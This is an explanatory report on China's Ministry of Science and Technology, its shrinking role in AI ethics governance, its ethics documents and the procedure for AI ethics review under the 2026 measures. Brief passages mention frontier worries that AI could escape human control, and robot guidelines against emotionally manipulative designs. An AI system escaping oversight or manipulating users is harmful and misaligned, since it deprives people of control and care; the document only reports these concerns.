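# China's Ministry of Science and Technology and AI ethics governance

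## What the ministry is and how its authority over AI has changed

China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) plans the country's scientific research and funds much of it. It grew out of a state commission founded in 1958 and took its present name in 1998. It belongs to the State Council, China's cabinet. Since 2023 it has also served as the office of a Communist Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission. Yin Hejun is the minister.

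AI ethics governance in China consists of official principles for developing and using AI, and a requirement that universities, institutes, hospitals and companies submit sensitive projects to an ethics committee. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led most of the early work on both, but its role has since shrunk. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, writes the binding rules for AI products, and by 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) had taken the lead on ethics review of AI.

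### The 2017 Plan

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan). At a State Council Information Office (2017) briefing the next day, Li Meng, a vice minister of MOST, said the plan began with a group of senior scientists who had proposed a national AI programme in July 2016. MOST, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning agency) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then drafted it with help from several hundred experts. All three officials who presented the plan at the briefing came from MOST, which fits the view of Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, Sheehan thinks the ministry was probably the lead author and is certain that it led the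 implementation.

The plan has three deadlines. In the English text, DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), the goals come to this:

| Deadline | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas |
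| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First laws, ethical norms and policy systems, and a capacity to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | World-leading, with China the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, ethical norms and policy system |

Anyone can check the industry targets against statistics, but the targets for rules are not quantifiable. An agency could plausibly claim to have met the first target for rules by publishing almost any document on AI ethics.

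The 2017 plan lists ethics among its "guarantee measures", the supports AI needs to grow, under a heading about norms "that promote the development of AI". The ethics tasks are fairly specific for the time. They include research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing accountability, early safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots, and a code of conduct for AI product designers. A separate passage on supervision adds tougher discipline for data abuse, invasion of privacy and unethical conduct. The plan also promotes AI for criminal investigation, community monitoring and military command, and the ethics passage does not single out those uses for caution.

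A leading small group, a committee of senior officials, was to coordinate the whole effort. The daily work went to the Plan Promotion Office inside MOST ("Implementation Office" in DigiChina's translation). The ministry launched it at a meeting on 15 November 2017, with representatives of fifteen ministries and commissions.

At the same meeting Wang Zhigang, soon to become minister, announced a Strategic Advisory Committee to advise the government on major decisions about AI. Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists 27 members: seventeen academicians, including the chairman, Pan Yunhe, five other researchers and professors, and five people from industry. Min Wanli, one of the industry members, told a business newspaper that the committee's job was strategic guidance, particularly on developing the AI industry. Apart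 from the launch, Murphy found press reports of only one event that the full committee attended, a work conference of the Promotion Office in February 2019. The ministry convened a different group for ethics in 2019, the Governance Expert Committee.

MOST thus took charge of the ethics of a technology that it also had orders to promote. It endorsed companies to build "open innovation platforms", beginning with Baidu for self-driving, Alibaba for smart cities and Tencent for medical images, according to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*. It also backed pilot zones of the kind the 2017 Plan had called for, and set aside about 534 million yuan of state money for one year's funding call under its 2030 major project on AI (Ministry of Science and Technology, 2021). In 2023 it and the National Natural Science Foundation started "AI for Science" to bring AI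 into fields such as drug discovery and gene research, according to Li's (2023) *Special Project of AI for Science Unveiled*. The conflict of interest is clearest with the platforms. An endorsement brings national and local government support and access to public data, as DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* explains, and the ministry that grants it can also close a platform that has caused severe harm, according to China Services Info's *AI development plan draws map for innovation*. A finding of serious harm against a platform would therefore also count against the ministry's own choice of company, though this does not prove that officials have been lenient.

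### Binding rules go to the internet regulator

The ministry led early work on AI plans and principles, but when the government began to write binding rules for AI products in 2021, CAC drafted them. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) lists the agencies that signed each set of rules. CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator issued the rules on recommendation algorithms in December 2021. CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security issued the rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated or AI-altered content, in November 2022. MOST signed neither set, although it had co-signed looser guidance on algorithms in September 2021.

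Sheehan's explanation is that MOST deals mainly with research and development, which makes it a poor fit for policing online content. The main aim of these rules was to control information, which is also why CAC exists. The rules came to address other concerns, such as protecting delivery workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, but by then CAC was already in charge of drafting them.

ChatGPT helped the ministry regain some of its influence over AI. CAC's draft rules on generative AI, published in April 2023, covered the data used to train models as well as online content. Sheehan thought at the time that this turn towards the underlying technology might raise the ministry's profile again. In July, MOST co-signed the final 2023 generative AI measures, which were much less restrictive than the draft. Co-signing is a modest role, however. In Sheehan's account, CAC writes the draft, often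 with help from experts attached to other ministries, and adds those ministries as signatories at the end to win their support and strengthen enforcement.

### The 2023 reorganisation

By the time the Communist Party reorganised the ministry, CAC had taken over product regulation. The Party's Central Committee approved the reform at the end of February 2023 and published it in March, with changes at the national level due by the end of that year.

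The change began when the Party set up the Central Science and Technology Commission and abolished four older coordinating groups, including the leading small group that the State Council had put in charge of the 2017 Plan. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, became the commission's chairman, and final say over science policy moved from the State Council to the Party. The National Ethics Committee, which advises on ethics across all the sciences, also came under the commission.

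MOST then became the commission's office, the role CAC already played for the Party's cyberspace commission. This gave the ministry a direct line to the leadership and made it what Sheehan calls "an increasingly party-facing entity".

In the same reform the ministry gave up a good deal of its ordinary business:

- Science policy for farming and the countryside went to the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs.
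- Science policy for social development went to NDRC, the environment ministry, the National Health Commission and others.
- Planning for high-tech industry, along with guidance of the national science parks, went to MIIT.
- Recruitment of foreign experts went to the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security.

It also stopped evaluating and managing individual research projects and kept the more distant task of supervising how others run them.

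For AI, the transfer to MIIT mattered most. In 2017 the head of the ministry's department for high technology and industrialisation was one of the three officials who presented the 2017 Plan to the press. By 2023 MIIT was responsible for planning high-tech industry, and by 2025 it was also leading the drafting of the ethics review rules for AI. The transfer may not have caused MIIT's later role in ethics review, but AI ethics review extends to companies, and after 2023 MIIT was better placed to deal with them than the Ministry of Science and Technology.

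Yin Hejun replaced Wang Zhigang, minister since March 2018, in October 2023. Yin also directs the commission's office, so he answers to the cabinet as minister and to the Party as head of the commission's staff. He was still minister on 29 September 2026, when he presented research priorities for 2026 to 2030. Xinhua's *China outlines sci-tech priorities for 2026-2030 to underpin high-quality development* (2026) reports that he called for faster use of AI in scientific research and listed AI among the frontier technologies that need more research and development.

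The ministry is now closer to the people who decide national strategy but has less to do with the companies and products that most AI rules cover, so whether it has become stronger or weaker depends on the measure used. In July 2023 Sheehan expected that housing the new commission would probably give MOST a boost in AI governance. By 2026 he described its part in domestic AI regulation as "largely indirect", adding that the new balance was still not entirely clear.

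### Who does what now

Sheehan's 2026 guide is the most useful account of how agencies now divide the work, but he warns that outsiders can hardly see the turf wars between them and that parts of the guide are "(informed) speculation". He relies partly on public facts, such as who signed a regulation or whom the State Council put in charge of a plan, and partly on what people in China have told him.

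CAC's role is the best documented. It is the main author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules, which now cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labels on AI-made content. Developers must register certain algorithms and models with it and test models before release. For most of its time as an AI regulator, CAC focused on political content. Sheehan finds that over roughly the past two years it has widened its focus to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents. In 2025 two organisations under CAC published a framework of AI risks that discusses loss of human control over AI at length. Such questions were once addressed mainly in the ethics principles that MOST's expert committee wrote. CAC's standards body is now turning the framework into technical standards.

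NDRC has the broadest and least clearly defined remit, though its public role is clear. Since mid-2023 it has been the second signatory on key AI regulations, and it leads the implementation of "AI Plus", the State Council's 2025 initiative to spread AI through the economy. The State Council had turned to MOST to run the 2017 Plan, also a national programme. MOST had been promoting the AI Plus idea in 2024. The China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024) records that Wu Zhaohui, then a MOST vice minister, told a Beijing forum that March how the government was using AI Plus to bring AI into industry.

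Sheehan believes that after ChatGPT exposed China's gap with the United States, the leadership asked NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though nobody has announced this. He has heard but cannot confirm that an NDRC vice-chair runs a working group for this, and he does not know how well the coordination works. He was also told that the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's nearest equivalent to a national AI safety institute, falls under NDRC, after several parts of the bureaucracy had competed to control it. If he is right, MOST has lost its coordinating role as well as its lead on regulation, since the fifteen-ministry office it set up in 2017 had much the same purpose.

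MIIT oversees AI in industry, broadly defined. It co-signs CAC's regulations and does much of the technical work behind them, largely through subordinate bodies that set standards and run tests and certification. The best known is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank whose experts have worked closely with CAC. So MIIT already had technical staff and links to companies when it took the lead on AI ethics review.

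That leaves MOST with scientific strategy and funding. It advises the leadership on science and technology through the commission, plans how China can get past foreign "chokepoint" technologies, and remains a key funder of major national projects. People in China told Sheehan that the ministry is meant to be "the OSTP of China", after the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the American president. He is unsure how far the comparison holds, because MOST is more directly involved in allocating funds. If it roughly holds, MOST is an adviser that can influence the leadership's views on AI without having the power to stop a project.

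### The ministry abroad

Foreign governments have dealt with MOST on AI mostly as one member of a larger delegation. The main exception was the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where MOST's Wu Zhaohui, a former AI scientist, represented China. For the Paris summit of February 2025, China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier whose portfolio includes MIIT. The change was probably due in part to how China was invited, rather than to a demotion of MOST. According to Sheehan, Chinese leaders thought their invitation to Britain had come at the last minute, whereas France had invited them early and at leader level. He also suspects that the choice reflected the Paris meeting's different emphasis.

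The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side at the US-China dialogue on AI in May 2024, and the official Chinese summary listed MOST next, ahead of NDRC, CAC and MIIT. MOST also took part in a UK-China dialogue in May 2025. Its place in the newer American talks is less certain. In September 2026 the Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries had held a first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Neither report mentions MOST, though neither lists the delegates. Sheehan had recommended MOST to American officials as the best counterpart for discussing where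 the science of AI is heading and what it may do in the long run, and CAC for talks on mandatory testing of models.

MIIT has taken a more prominent role in AI ethics abroad as well as at home. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China released an action plan on international AI ethics governance that asks countries to manage ethics throughout an AI system's life and to sort risks into tiers. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) credits the guidance of MIIT "and relevant parties". MIIT will work with international organisations to carry out the plan and will promote the teaching of science and technology ethics in China's own education system.

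## The ministry's ethics documents and what force each has

China's current research ethics system, which covers AI along with the other sciences, took shape after a scandal in biology. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Within days MOST told the institutions involved to suspend the work. Provincial investigators found that he had used a forged ethics approval, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

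In 2003 the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and the health ministry issued guiding principles that barred scientists from implanting research embryos in a womb, but the principles had no penalties. Prosecutors therefore charged He Jiankui with an offence meant for unlicensed doctors, and legislators did not make implanting edited embryos a separate crime until December 2020. Most of MOST's publications on AI ethics are also soft law, meaning official guidance with no penalty of its own.

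### Law, Party directive and binding rules

In July 2019 a Party reform commission chaired by Xi Jinping approved the creation of the National Ethics Committee. MOST became the committee's secretariat. Subcommittees for AI, life sciences and medicine write guidance for their fields. Institutions' own ethics committees, not the national one, review ordinary projects.

The system gained a firmer legal basis in December 2021, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress revised the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, the general statute on research. The revised law makes institutes, universities and companies responsible for the ethics of their own work and requires them to set up a way to review it. It also forbids research that violates science and technology ethics, and this ban carries penalties. The authorities can end a project, take back public money and confiscate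 illegal gains. In serious cases they can also name the offender publicly and bar them from state-funded research for a period. But the law does not define a violation of ethics, so an official who wants to punish one has to find the standard in lower-ranking documents.

The most authoritative of those is the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (the 2022 Opinions), which the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued jointly in March 2022. "Opinions" from these two offices are instructions to the bureaucracy rather than advice. The 2022 Opinions set out five principles, which MOST repeated in its later guidelines on responsible research conduct: promote human well-being, respect the right to life, uphold fairness and justice, control risks reasonably, and stay open and transparent. AI is one of three priority fields,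 along with life sciences and medicine. Institutions in these fields must set up an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive matters.

Ministries then had to turn the directive into a procedure. MOST and nine other bodies did so for all the sciences in the 2023 Measures, which cite the revised law and the 2022 Opinions as their basis. The 2026 AI Measures, which MIIT announced on 3 April 2026, set out a procedure for AI. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "trial guideline" in English, which could lead a foreign developer to think they are optional. But their Chinese title uses the same word as the 2023 rules, *banfa* ("measures").

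A document's covering note is generally a better guide to its force than its title. MOST sent out the 2023 Measures with an instruction to implement them, but a few months later it published guidelines on brain-computer interfaces for researchers' reference.

In October 2025, legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Under the article, the state will support AI research, improve ethics norms for AI, and strengthen risk monitoring and assessment. Concordia AI, a consultancy that works on AI safety in China, noted in its newsletter AI Safety in China that the article is in a chapter on state support for cybersecurity and creates no new binding duties for developers. In practice, it gives agencies a mandate to write more ethics norms.

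| Document | Date | Issuer | Addressee | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law on Progress of Science and Technology, revised | December 2021 | National People's Congress Standing Committee | Researchers and their institutions | Law, with penalties |
| Cybersecurity Law, revised, Article 20 | October 2025 | National People's Congress Standing Committee | The state | Law, but no new duty for developers |
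| 2022 Opinions | March 2022 | General offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council | Government departments and institutions | Party and government directive |
| 2023 Measures | September 2023 | MOST and nine other bodies | Institutions in all the sciences | Binding administrative rule |
| 2026 AI Measures | Spring 2026 | MIIT and nine other departments | Organisations that develop AI | Binding administrative rule |
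| Governance Principles | June 2019 | Governance Expert Committee | Everyone involved in developing AI | Soft law |
| Ethical Norms | September 2021 | Governance Expert Committee | Everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI | Soft law |
| Guidelines on research conduct | December 2023 | A department of MOST | Researchers, institutions, journals and reviewers | Soft law |
| Guidelines for particular technologies | 2024 to 2026 | Subcommittees of the National Ethics Committee, through MOST | Researchers and their institutions | Soft law |

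The soft law still matters to developers because other rules do not cover much research. In a 2025 *Science* article summarised by AI Safety in China, a group of Chinese legal and industry experts described the country's AI regulation as aimed at companies that provide AI services, with exemptions for scientific research and open-sourcing models. A laboratory that has not released anything to the public may therefore face ethics review, and the guidance that informs it, well before it has to deal with CAC.

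### The Governance Expert Committee and the 2019 Principles

MOST's first documents on AI ethics came out of the 2017 Plan's call for ethical norms, separately from the system that followed the He case. In February 2019 the ministry convened the Governance Expert Committee under Xue Lan, a technology policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. On 17 June the committee published eight Governance Principles, subtitled "Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) renders them in English as harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance.

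Several of the eight principles are more concrete than their names suggest. Fairness means removing bias at every stage from data collection to application. Privacy includes a way for people to withdraw permission to use their data. Shared responsibility means that developers and users should both be accountable, and that people have a right to know the risks of an AI application. Agile governance, which means changing the rules as the technology changes, includes research into the risks of more advanced AI. None of the principles comes with a deadline, a test or a body that handles complaints.

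Much of this was common ground internationally. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) describes how researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence compared more than twenty well-known sets of AI principles. The recurring themes were security and privacy, safety and reliability, transparency, accountability, and fairness, and the committee's text covers all of them. It is more distinctive where it touches on Chinese policy, as in its principles that AI should narrow the gaps between regions and that international cooperation should respect each country's own way of governing AI.

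Wu and colleagues also argued that putting principles into practice requires engineering methods to test a system, explain its output and trace a decision back to the data and code that produced it. In 2020 they judged such methods too immature for wide commercial use. That may be why the committee asked developers only to "gradually achieve" auditability and traceability. The request was realistic, but a company could claim to be meeting it with almost any level of effort.

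### The 2021 Ethical Norms

On 25 September 2021 the committee followed the Principles with the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the Norms), a longer text in 25 articles. Six basic requirements apply to everyone: promote human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, take responsibility, and improve one's understanding of ethics. Eighteen specific ones apply to four kinds of activity:

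- **Management** (five articles) covers policymaking, funding and supervision. Officials should define the limits of their own powers, respect people's privacy, freedom and dignity, and watch for risks.
- **Research and development** (four articles) includes self-review, better data, more transparent algorithms, and stronger ethics review of data collection and algorithm design to avoid bias.
- **Supply** (four articles) covers making, running and selling AI products. Suppliers should tell users when a product uses AI, explain its limits, offer an easy way to opt out and prepare for emergencies.
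- **Use** (five articles) includes checking a product before using it, avoiding misuse and reporting security flaws.

The Norms cover officials, which is unusual for a text on AI ethics, though the committee had no power to make officials comply. They contain no penalties, although they have numbered articles and an entry-into-force clause, as a regulation would. Governments, companies and universities "may" write more detailed rules based on them, and the committee, an advisory body, is responsible for interpreting them.

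The best-known passage, in the article on the basic requirements, calls for people to have "the right to withdraw from interaction with AI at any time" and "the right to stop the operation of an AI system at any time", and for AI to always be under human control.

In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) calls that last phrase the "first hint" that specific concerns about frontier AI safety were entering Chinese policy. The concern is that very capable systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Senior leaders had talked for years about keeping AI "controllable", but Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. He also cautions that the Norms were soft law from a single ministry and did not necessarily reflect the Party leadership's views.

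The surrounding text allows a milder reading. A right to refuse an AI service, leave a conversation or switch a system off is also ordinary consumer protection, and the article for suppliers asks them to make opting out easy. The committee may have been thinking about customers as much as about AI escaping human control. But its 2019 Principles had already called for research into "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". This supports Sheehan's view of what worried the committee, though it also suggests that the first hint came two years earlier than he says. Xue Lan's own position became much clearer in October 2023, when he joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in writing a paper that warned unchecked AI could lead to the "marginalization or extinction of humanity".

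In the same month, Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for governing AI internationally. It calls for ensuring that AI always remains under human control. Sheehan thinks this phrase echoes the Norms and concludes that the top leadership had now endorsed it. The link is plausible because the wording is similar and academics on advisory bodies have more influence on policy in China than in the United States. But the similarity does not prove that the drafters took the phrase from the committee, since human control was by then a common theme in AI principles worldwide.

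Within China, the Norms have acquired some force through local guidance. In December 2024 Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued municipal operating guidance on ethics review and told local departments to follow it. The bureau lists the Norms among its legal and regulatory grounds, alongside the revised law and the 2023 Measures. It also adds a category of activity that needs review, covering the management, development, supply and use of AI, the same four activities as in the Norms. Although the Norms are voluntary nationally, they can help decide what an institution in Chongqing has to submit, so a developer should check the local rules before treating them as optional.

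### Guidelines for particular fields

Since the end of 2023, MOST has published guidance on narrower subjects. Most of it comes from the subcommittees of the National Ethics Committee, whereas the Governance Expert Committee wrote the earlier Principles and Norms. The newer guidance is the most practical of the ministry's ethics documents for someone preparing a project, because it describes what a careful reviewer is likely to ask about.

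The guidelines on responsible research conduct of December 2023 apply to research in any field, and MOST's supervision department sent them to local science departments for reference. They allow generative AI in research but restrict how researchers use it:

- Researchers must not use it to generate a funding application directly.
- They should label AI-generated content, above all facts and opinions, and explain how they produced it.
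- They must not use AI-generated references that they have not checked, and should generally not cite as an original source anything that another author has labelled as AI-generated.
- They cannot list an AI system as a co-author, and should disclose how they used one in the methods section or an appendix.
- Peer reviewers need the organiser's consent before they use it, and must keep the material they are reviewing from leaking.

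Journals should ask authors which software they used, which version, and when. Most of these points are easy to follow, though a funder would struggle to prove that an applicant had used a model to write the proposal.

In February 2024 MOST published guidelines on brain-computer interfaces, devices that record brain activity and use machine learning to turn it into commands for a computer or a prosthetic limb. The AI subcommittee wants research to concentrate on restoring lost movement, speech or sensation. It would allow some work on enhancing healthy people's abilities, such as attention or memory, but only under strict rules and with a clear benefit. Participants must consent in writing and can leave at any stage without conditions. An ethics committee should approve which neural data the team collects and who may see them. Before implanting electrodes, researchers should compare the risks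 and benefits with those of other treatments and show that surgery is necessary. The subcommittee also warns against interfaces that replace or weaken human judgement before the technology has proved better than people and won broad public acceptance.

Some of the later guidelines read more like orders. In its April 2025 guidelines on virtual reality, the AI subcommittee writes that products should pass ethics review under the relevant national rules before they go on sale, and that companies should regularly submit reports on how their products affect children. It does not say who should receive the reports. That July the ministry issued guidelines on driving automation, with different norms for different types of system, according to Wang (2025), *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*. The priority is to protect human life inside and outside the vehicle. If a crash is unavoidable,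 the system should look for ways to minimise harm, according to Li (2025), *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*.

The medical subcommittee's August 2026 guidelines on AI in medical imaging give developers more specific guidance. The doctor must make the final diagnosis. Developers should test a model on different machines, in different hospitals and on different groups of patients, label any synthetic images, and never use them to exaggerate the model's performance. Ethics committees should keep checking after launch whether the model's accuracy has drifted. The subcommittee lists both the 2019 Principles and the 2021 Norms among its references, so the older texts still inform new guidance.

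The most recent guidelines, on intelligent robots, appeared on 30 November 2026. The AI subcommittee wrote them, and People's Daily reported that they too are for researchers' reference. A robot should carry an easily recognisable mark showing what it is, and developers must not hide that it is not human or make it imitate a person in a way that misleads people. They should also build in a way for a human to take over and pause, adjust or stop the robot when necessary. Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, told Science and Technology Daily, the ministry's own newspaper, that robots need this more than software does because an engineer can often reverse a program's mistake, while a robot's mistake may be a physical act that no one can undo.

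Robots for children, older people or people with disabilities need a separate risk assessment and a design that guards against over-reliance and emotional manipulation. According to Xinhua's Chinese report on the guidelines, developers of robots meant for emotional interaction or long-term companionship should also assess how attached users may become and how hard they may find it to leave, and give them a way to end the relationship. Developers must not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment. An ethics committee could check this by asking what the team trains the system to maximise and which figures it tracks. A company could still get much the same result by optimising for customer retention, so the committee would need to check for substitute targets too.

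Commercial pressure may well work against the guidelines. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that China's larger robotics companies had revenue of more than 300 billion yuan in 2025 and 165.5 billion in the first half of 2026, up 24.5 per cent on a year earlier. The guidelines are offered to researchers for reference, so they will do little to counter that pressure unless ethics committees choose to apply them.

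Developers of robots that keep learning after they leave the laboratory should specify which decisions the robot may make alone and when a person must confirm them. They should also ensure that learning does not take the robot's behaviour beyond what people can supervise. After initial approval, the team should reassess the risks whenever the robot receives a major technical update, gains a new function or more autonomy, or moves to a new setting. The team should return to the ethics committee if necessary and keep a record.

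## How an AI project goes through ethics review

Two sets of rules govern the ethics review of an AI project. The 2026 AI Measures apply first, and under their Article 35, the 2023 Measures cover anything the AI Measures leave out. An applicant needs both texts because, for example, the 2026 AI Measures set the deadline for a decision, but only the 2023 Measures set the number of votes a project needs.

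MIIT opened a draft of the newer rules to public comment from 7 August to 22 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2025). The final text is dated 20 March 2026, but MIIT published it on 2 April, though some accounts give 3 April. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) reproduces the covering notice, which lists MIIT first among the ten issuers and MOST fourth, after NDRC and the Ministry of Education. Some summaries get this wrong, including SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), which presents MOST and MIIT as joint leads.

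These are the main numbers and the articles that set them. Days are calendar days unless marked otherwise.

| Requirement | Number | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Size of an ethics committee | At least 7 members | 2023 Measures, 7 |
| Attendance at a review meeting | At least 5 members | 2026 AI Measures, 14 |
| Votes for a decision | Two-thirds of members present | 2023 Measures, 16 |
| Time for a decision | 30 days from acceptance, extendable | 2026 AI Measures, 16 |
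| Appeal | Within 3 working days | 2026 AI Measures, 16 |
| Expert re-examination panel | At least 5 experts, two-thirds of all of them in favour | 2023 Measures, 28 and 30 |
| Time for expert re-examination | 30 days from receipt | 2026 AI Measures, 23 |
| Emergency review | 72 hours | 2026 AI Measures, 27 |
| Gap between follow-up reviews | 12 months at most, or 6 for listed projects | 2026 AI Measures, 17 and 25 |
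| Registering a new committee or an approved listed project | Within 30 days | 2023 Measures, 43 and 44 |
| Annual report | By 31 March | 2023 Measures, 45 |

### Scope and choice of reviewer

The 2026 AI Measures cover research and development in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They do not exempt small teams, academic work or open-source models. The 2023 Measures also require review of research on people, including research that uses their personal data. A team that trains a model on customer records may therefore need a review even if it sees little risk in the product.

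The project leader first assesses the project's risks, using a method that the organisation's ethics committee has drawn up, and applies for review if the project is in scope. Local rules, such as Chongqing's, can widen that scope. Before work starts, a project with a foreign partner must also pass any ethics review that the partner's country requires.

The organisation's own ethics committee usually does the review. It must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, as well as both men and women and someone from outside the organisation. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a commentary with an English translation, concludes that every organisation developing AI must have such a committee. The requirement in the Chinese text is probably narrower, because it is tied to Article 4 of the 2023 Measures. Like the 2022 Opinions,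 that article requires a committee only for ethically sensitive research, and neither document defines "sensitive".

Organisations with no ethics committee or an inadequate one, and researchers with no employer, apply to a service centre. Provincial authorities and central ministries can set up these centres within existing organisations and must supervise them. Each centre needs full-time staff and may offer review, re-examination, training and advice. It may not both review and re-examine the same project. The August 2025 draft, which CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) gives in English, did not include this ban. But a centre may advise a company on its application and then review that application, which is also a conflict of interest.

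Applicants should find out early whether there is a centre they can use. MIIT launched a pilot programme for ethics review and services only in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Beijing News reported that it was still organising trials in several cities in late August. Under the 2023 Measures, an organisation could instead commission another institution's committee in writing. It is unclear whether that option is still available for AI projects, because the 2026 AI Measures mention only service centres for the same situation.

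### The application and the procedure

The application has three main parts:

- A project plan, with the purpose, staff, funding, algorithms, data sources, test methods, intended products and expected users.
- An assessment of the ethical risks, with plans for monitoring, preventing and responding to them.
- A signed commitment to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

The draft required the risk assessment to cover misuse and abuse of the technology as well as its intended use, but the final text mentions only the expected application. This is a significant loss because a system that is harmless in its intended use can be dangerous when misused. A committee can still ask about misuse, because the list of required materials is not exhaustive.

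If an application is incomplete, the reviewer must tell the applicant in one go everything that is needed. The 30 days for a decision run from the day the reviewer accepts the application, so time spent completing it does not count.

After accepting an application, the reviewer chooses one of three procedures. The general procedure requires a meeting. Under the simplified procedure, the chair picks two members to conduct the review. This procedure is available for projects no riskier than everyday life, for small changes that do not worsen the balance of risk and benefit, and for follow-up reviews where nothing major has changed. If either member objects, has doubts or disagrees with the other, the project goes to a full meeting.

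The emergency procedure is for public emergencies. Under the 2023 Measures, its 72-hour limit includes any expert re-examination. If a project needs re-examination, the committee generally has 36 hours for its own review, which leaves the experts about 36 hours. The Measures also forbid lowering the standard of review because of an emergency.

### What reviewers assess and decide

Article 15 of the 2026 AI Measures sets six criteria:

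- Human well-being: whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- Fairness: whether the choice of training data and the system's design are reasonable, and what the team has done to prevent bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation", such as software that overworks delivery riders.
- Controllability: whether the system copes with unusual conditions, whether users can intervene, and whether there are plans for monitoring and emergencies.
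- Transparency: whether the team discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks, and uses effective methods to make it explainable.
- Accountability: whether logs allow someone to trace what happened at each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
- Privacy: whether the team protects private data from collection to use.

Privacy was not a separate criterion in the draft. None of the six criteria has a pass mark, such as a maximum error rate or a required test, so two competent committees could reach different decisions on the same project. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) expect the emphasis to vary with the product. They think well-being and controllability matter most for a chatbot that offers emotional support. For a robot, they put accountability and privacy first, because its sensors may record passers-by without their noticing.

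The reviewer can approve the project, send it back for revision and another review, or reject it. Geopolitechs translates the second option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese is *xiugai hou zaishen*, "review again after revision". The 2023 Measures include both options, approval after revision and another review after revision. The wording of the 2026 AI Measures does not rule out other decisions, so a committee might still grant conditional approval, but a company asked for changes should plan for a second review.

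An applicant who disagrees with a decision has three working days to appeal to the committee or service centre that made it. If that body finds the grounds sufficient, it must decide again within seven working days. Neither rule provides for an appeal to an outside body.

### Expert re-examination

Three kinds of AI development need a second review, which the government organises:

1. Systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.
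2. Algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness.
3. Highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that pose risks to safety or health.

The wording matches items five to seven of the 2023 list, whose other four items concern biology and brain implants. The Chinese text of the second item has "and", but CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) has "or". On a strict reading of the Chinese, a system needs both abilities to qualify. 段 and colleagues suggest companion robots as a possible example of the first item, virtual presenters with large audiences for the second, and highly autonomous industrial robots for the third.

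The organisation's own committee decides whether a project is on the list of those that need re-examination. If the committee approves a listed project at the first stage, the organisation applies for re-examination. Companies owned by the central government and institutions directly under central bodies apply to the relevant ministry, and all other organisations apply to the provincial authority. Members of the original committee cannot sit on the re-examination panel.

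The experts review the committee's opinion instead of starting over. They check whether it complies with the law and assesses the risks and safeguards reasonably, given the needs of technological development and conditions in China. This gives them some room to weigh the national interest in a technology against its risks. They can only agree or disagree, and the committee then bases its final decision on their opinion.

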